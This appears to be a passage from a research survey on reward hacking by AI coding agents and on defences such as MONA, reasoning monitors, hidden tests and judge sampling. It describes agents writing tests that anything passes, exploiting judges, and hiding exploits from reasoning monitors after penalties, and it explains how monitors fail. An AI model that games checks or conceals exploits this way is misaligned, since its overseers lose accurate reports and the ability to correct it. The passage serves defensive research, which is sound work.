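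Suppose a repair agent first prepares a set of tests and then writes the repair, which earns 1 if it passes those tests. It has three ways to begin:

| First step | Chance that the repair passes | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 40% | 0.8 |
| Write tests that anything passes | 100% | 0.1 |
| Trace the fault, then write thorough tests | 70% | 0.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the later reward for passing the tests, so the agent learns to write empty tests. Under MONA, the first step is rewarded only with the overseer's approval, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. The reward for passing them counts only toward the second step. Even if the overseer mistakenly gave empty tests the same 0.8 as thorough ones, the easy reward that follows would not make the agent prefer them.

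The last row shows a loss in performance. Tracing the fault would raise the rate of genuine repairs from 40% to 70%, but the agent never learns to do it because this overseer rates it as a detour. Training on a hidden test suite that the agent could not influence would have taught it to trace the fault. The size of the loss depends on how often the overseer rates good plans as bad, which may happen often on long tasks because judges have trouble scoring single steps.

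MONA also lets the agent exploit the overseer within a single step, for example by writing empty tests that look thorough enough to earn 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they consider single-step exploitation easier to deal with. But MONA gives the agent something to learn from even when every attempt fails. Like some of the shaping methods, it credits each step with its own bonus and doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring policy is the best one.

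### Penalties that hide the evidence

Penalising visible signs of exploitation can hide it without stopping it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the run, words associated with exploitation became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest exploitation became 26% more frequent. The share of exploits that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

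If the 26% rise reflects the number of exploits, those the model did not mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of exploitation stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Both figures come from one small run that was not part of any released model.

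*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues in which monitoring only a model's outputs also made its reasoning less open.

A developer therefore has to choose between using a signal to train the agent and using it to monitor the agent. Yang, Guo and colleagues kept their judge out of training because of its cost, which also let them use it to monitor the policy. But a judge kept out of training can still be misled by a policy trained against a different judge. Wong and colleagues tested three judges on responses from a policy that had been trained only against a fourth. The three judges' accuracy fell by 30 to 34%, compared with 43% for the judge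 used in training.

### Which defences need true outcomes

True outcomes and successes are different things. A software repair with a test suite has a true outcome for every attempt, even if nearly all the outcomes are zero. The defences differ in which of the two they need:

| Defence | How it learns what is good or bad | Needs the agent to succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Armor | Another model confirms defects | No |
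| ImpossibleRubrics | Certificates written in advance | No |
| DynamicRubric | Ranked example responses | No |
| Rubric dropout | Nothing beyond the usual judge | No |
| RSPO | The outcome of every attempt it trains on | Yes |
| Monitors | Examples of exploitation | No |
| MONA | An overseer's forecast | No |

RSPO protects best against a bad judge because the judge's scores are never used to update the main agent, but it needs the successes that sparse-reward tasks lack. Retraining a judge on fresh attempts, as Choudhury did, has the same limitation if the labels come only from outcomes. The other methods can run without successes, but most then rely on another model's evaluations, and that model may miss the same errors as the judge.

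Hidden tests that an agent passes too rarely to train on can still help detect exploitation. Suppose the judge accepts 30 of 100 repairs and only one of the 100 passes the hidden tests. The agent can learn little from those results, but they show the developer that at least 29 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. The developer can use this information to decide when to stop training, when to retrain the judge, or which dropout rate to use. The tests can't detect every exploit, since an agent that copies a leaked solution also passes them.

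Where no verifier exists, a person has to check some attempts, perhaps with the help of a judge that can inspect the files or the app. Checking 50 randomly chosen attempts that the judge accepted would estimate the judge's precision to within about 14 percentage points, enough to notice a fall from 80% to 50%. The attempts have to be chosen at random because a sample of only those flagged by a monitor will miss the exploits that the agent has learned to hide from it.
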